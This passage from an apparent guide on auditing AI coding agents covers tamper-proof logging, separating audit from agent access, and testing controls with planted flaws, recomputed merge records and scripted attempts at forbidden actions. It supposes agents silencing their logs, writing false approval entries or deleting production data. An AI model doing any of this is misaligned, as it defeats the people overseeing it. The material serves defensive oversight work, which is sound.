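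NIST guidance for government contractors, reproduced in *Nist 800-171 R2 task list*, recommends that the staff who manage access don't also manage audit functions. The same separation is useful for agents. The payments company could send each event immediately to storage in an account that developers and their agents can't administer. The credentials on the laptop would allow new entries but not changes or deletions. Someone outside the development team would control how long entries are kept.

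This arrangement protects entries that have arrived, but an agent could still stop the client from sending new ones. The company should set up an alert for when a running agent's entries stop arriving, and compare the agent log with records from other systems. If GitHub shows 60 merges in a day and the agent log accounts for only 52, someone needs to find out where the other eight came from. They may be ordinary human merges, or the log may be missing sessions.

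An agent can also write a false entry to storage that nobody can edit afterward. If the agent writes "the technical lead approved this change", the entry proves only that the agent wrote it. The record of a person's decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use. A database server's log is also better evidence of a deletion than the agent's summary of its work.

### Testing whether the controls work

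The PCAOB ranks performing a control again above inspecting documents, and a company can apply the same principle to its agents without waiting for an auditor. Each of these tests replaces a common document with an observed result:

| Question | Evidence a company might file | Test of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers stop bad changes? | A list of approvals | Plant known flaws and count how many they reject |
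| Did every merge meet the rule? | The change log | Recompute the result from the code host's records |
| Can the agent delete production data? | A copy of the access policy | Try to delete a decoy database with the agent's credentials |
| Does the log capture the agent's actions? | A screenshot showing that logging is on | Run 50 known commands and count how many appear |

**Planted changes** let a company estimate how often reviewers catch flaws, as Anthropic did for permission prompts in its dangerous-command experiment. Suppose the payments company submits 40 flawed changes over three months and reviewers reject 30. The observed catch rate is 75%, and the true rate is plausibly between 60% and 86%. That range is wide but much more informative than a 100% approval record. The release pipeline should block every planted change so that a missed one can't reach customers.

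Staff should know that these tests happen but not when. Managers should avoid using the results to punish individuals, or reviewers may start rejecting anything unfamiliar. The company can watch for this by counting how many ordinary changes reviewers reject without a good reason. For a few approved changes, someone can ask the reviewer what they read, what they tested and what they left to an agent. The answers may reveal that no person considered a change before it was approved. Tests with planted flaws can miss this problem if the reviewing agent catches the flaws.

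**Recomputing the evidence**, as in Bashi's gate test, finds every violation visible in the code host's records, so the company doesn't need to sample them. The program that does this should fetch every run of a required check, because GitHub returns only the latest run by default and a rerun could hide an earlier failure. Manji suggests that another engineer run the program, since Manji both directed the agents and checked their merges. An internal auditor with read-only access would be even more independent.

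A company can test what the agent's access allows by attempting forbidden actions. It starts a session on an ordinary developer's machine, with the same client, settings and identity that the agent uses. A script then tries to push to the protected branch, approve its own change, edit the protection rules, read a decoy password and switch off the log. A script is better than asking the model to try these actions, because the model might refuse, and a refusal on one day doesn't show whether the server would have blocked the command.

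The tester should record whether the action failed, which system stopped it and whether the attempt appears in a log the agent can't edit. The test should cover unattended build jobs, and the company should repeat it after updating the client or changing its settings. If the script can switch off the log, the company should fix that first, because it might never find out about an agent that did the same.
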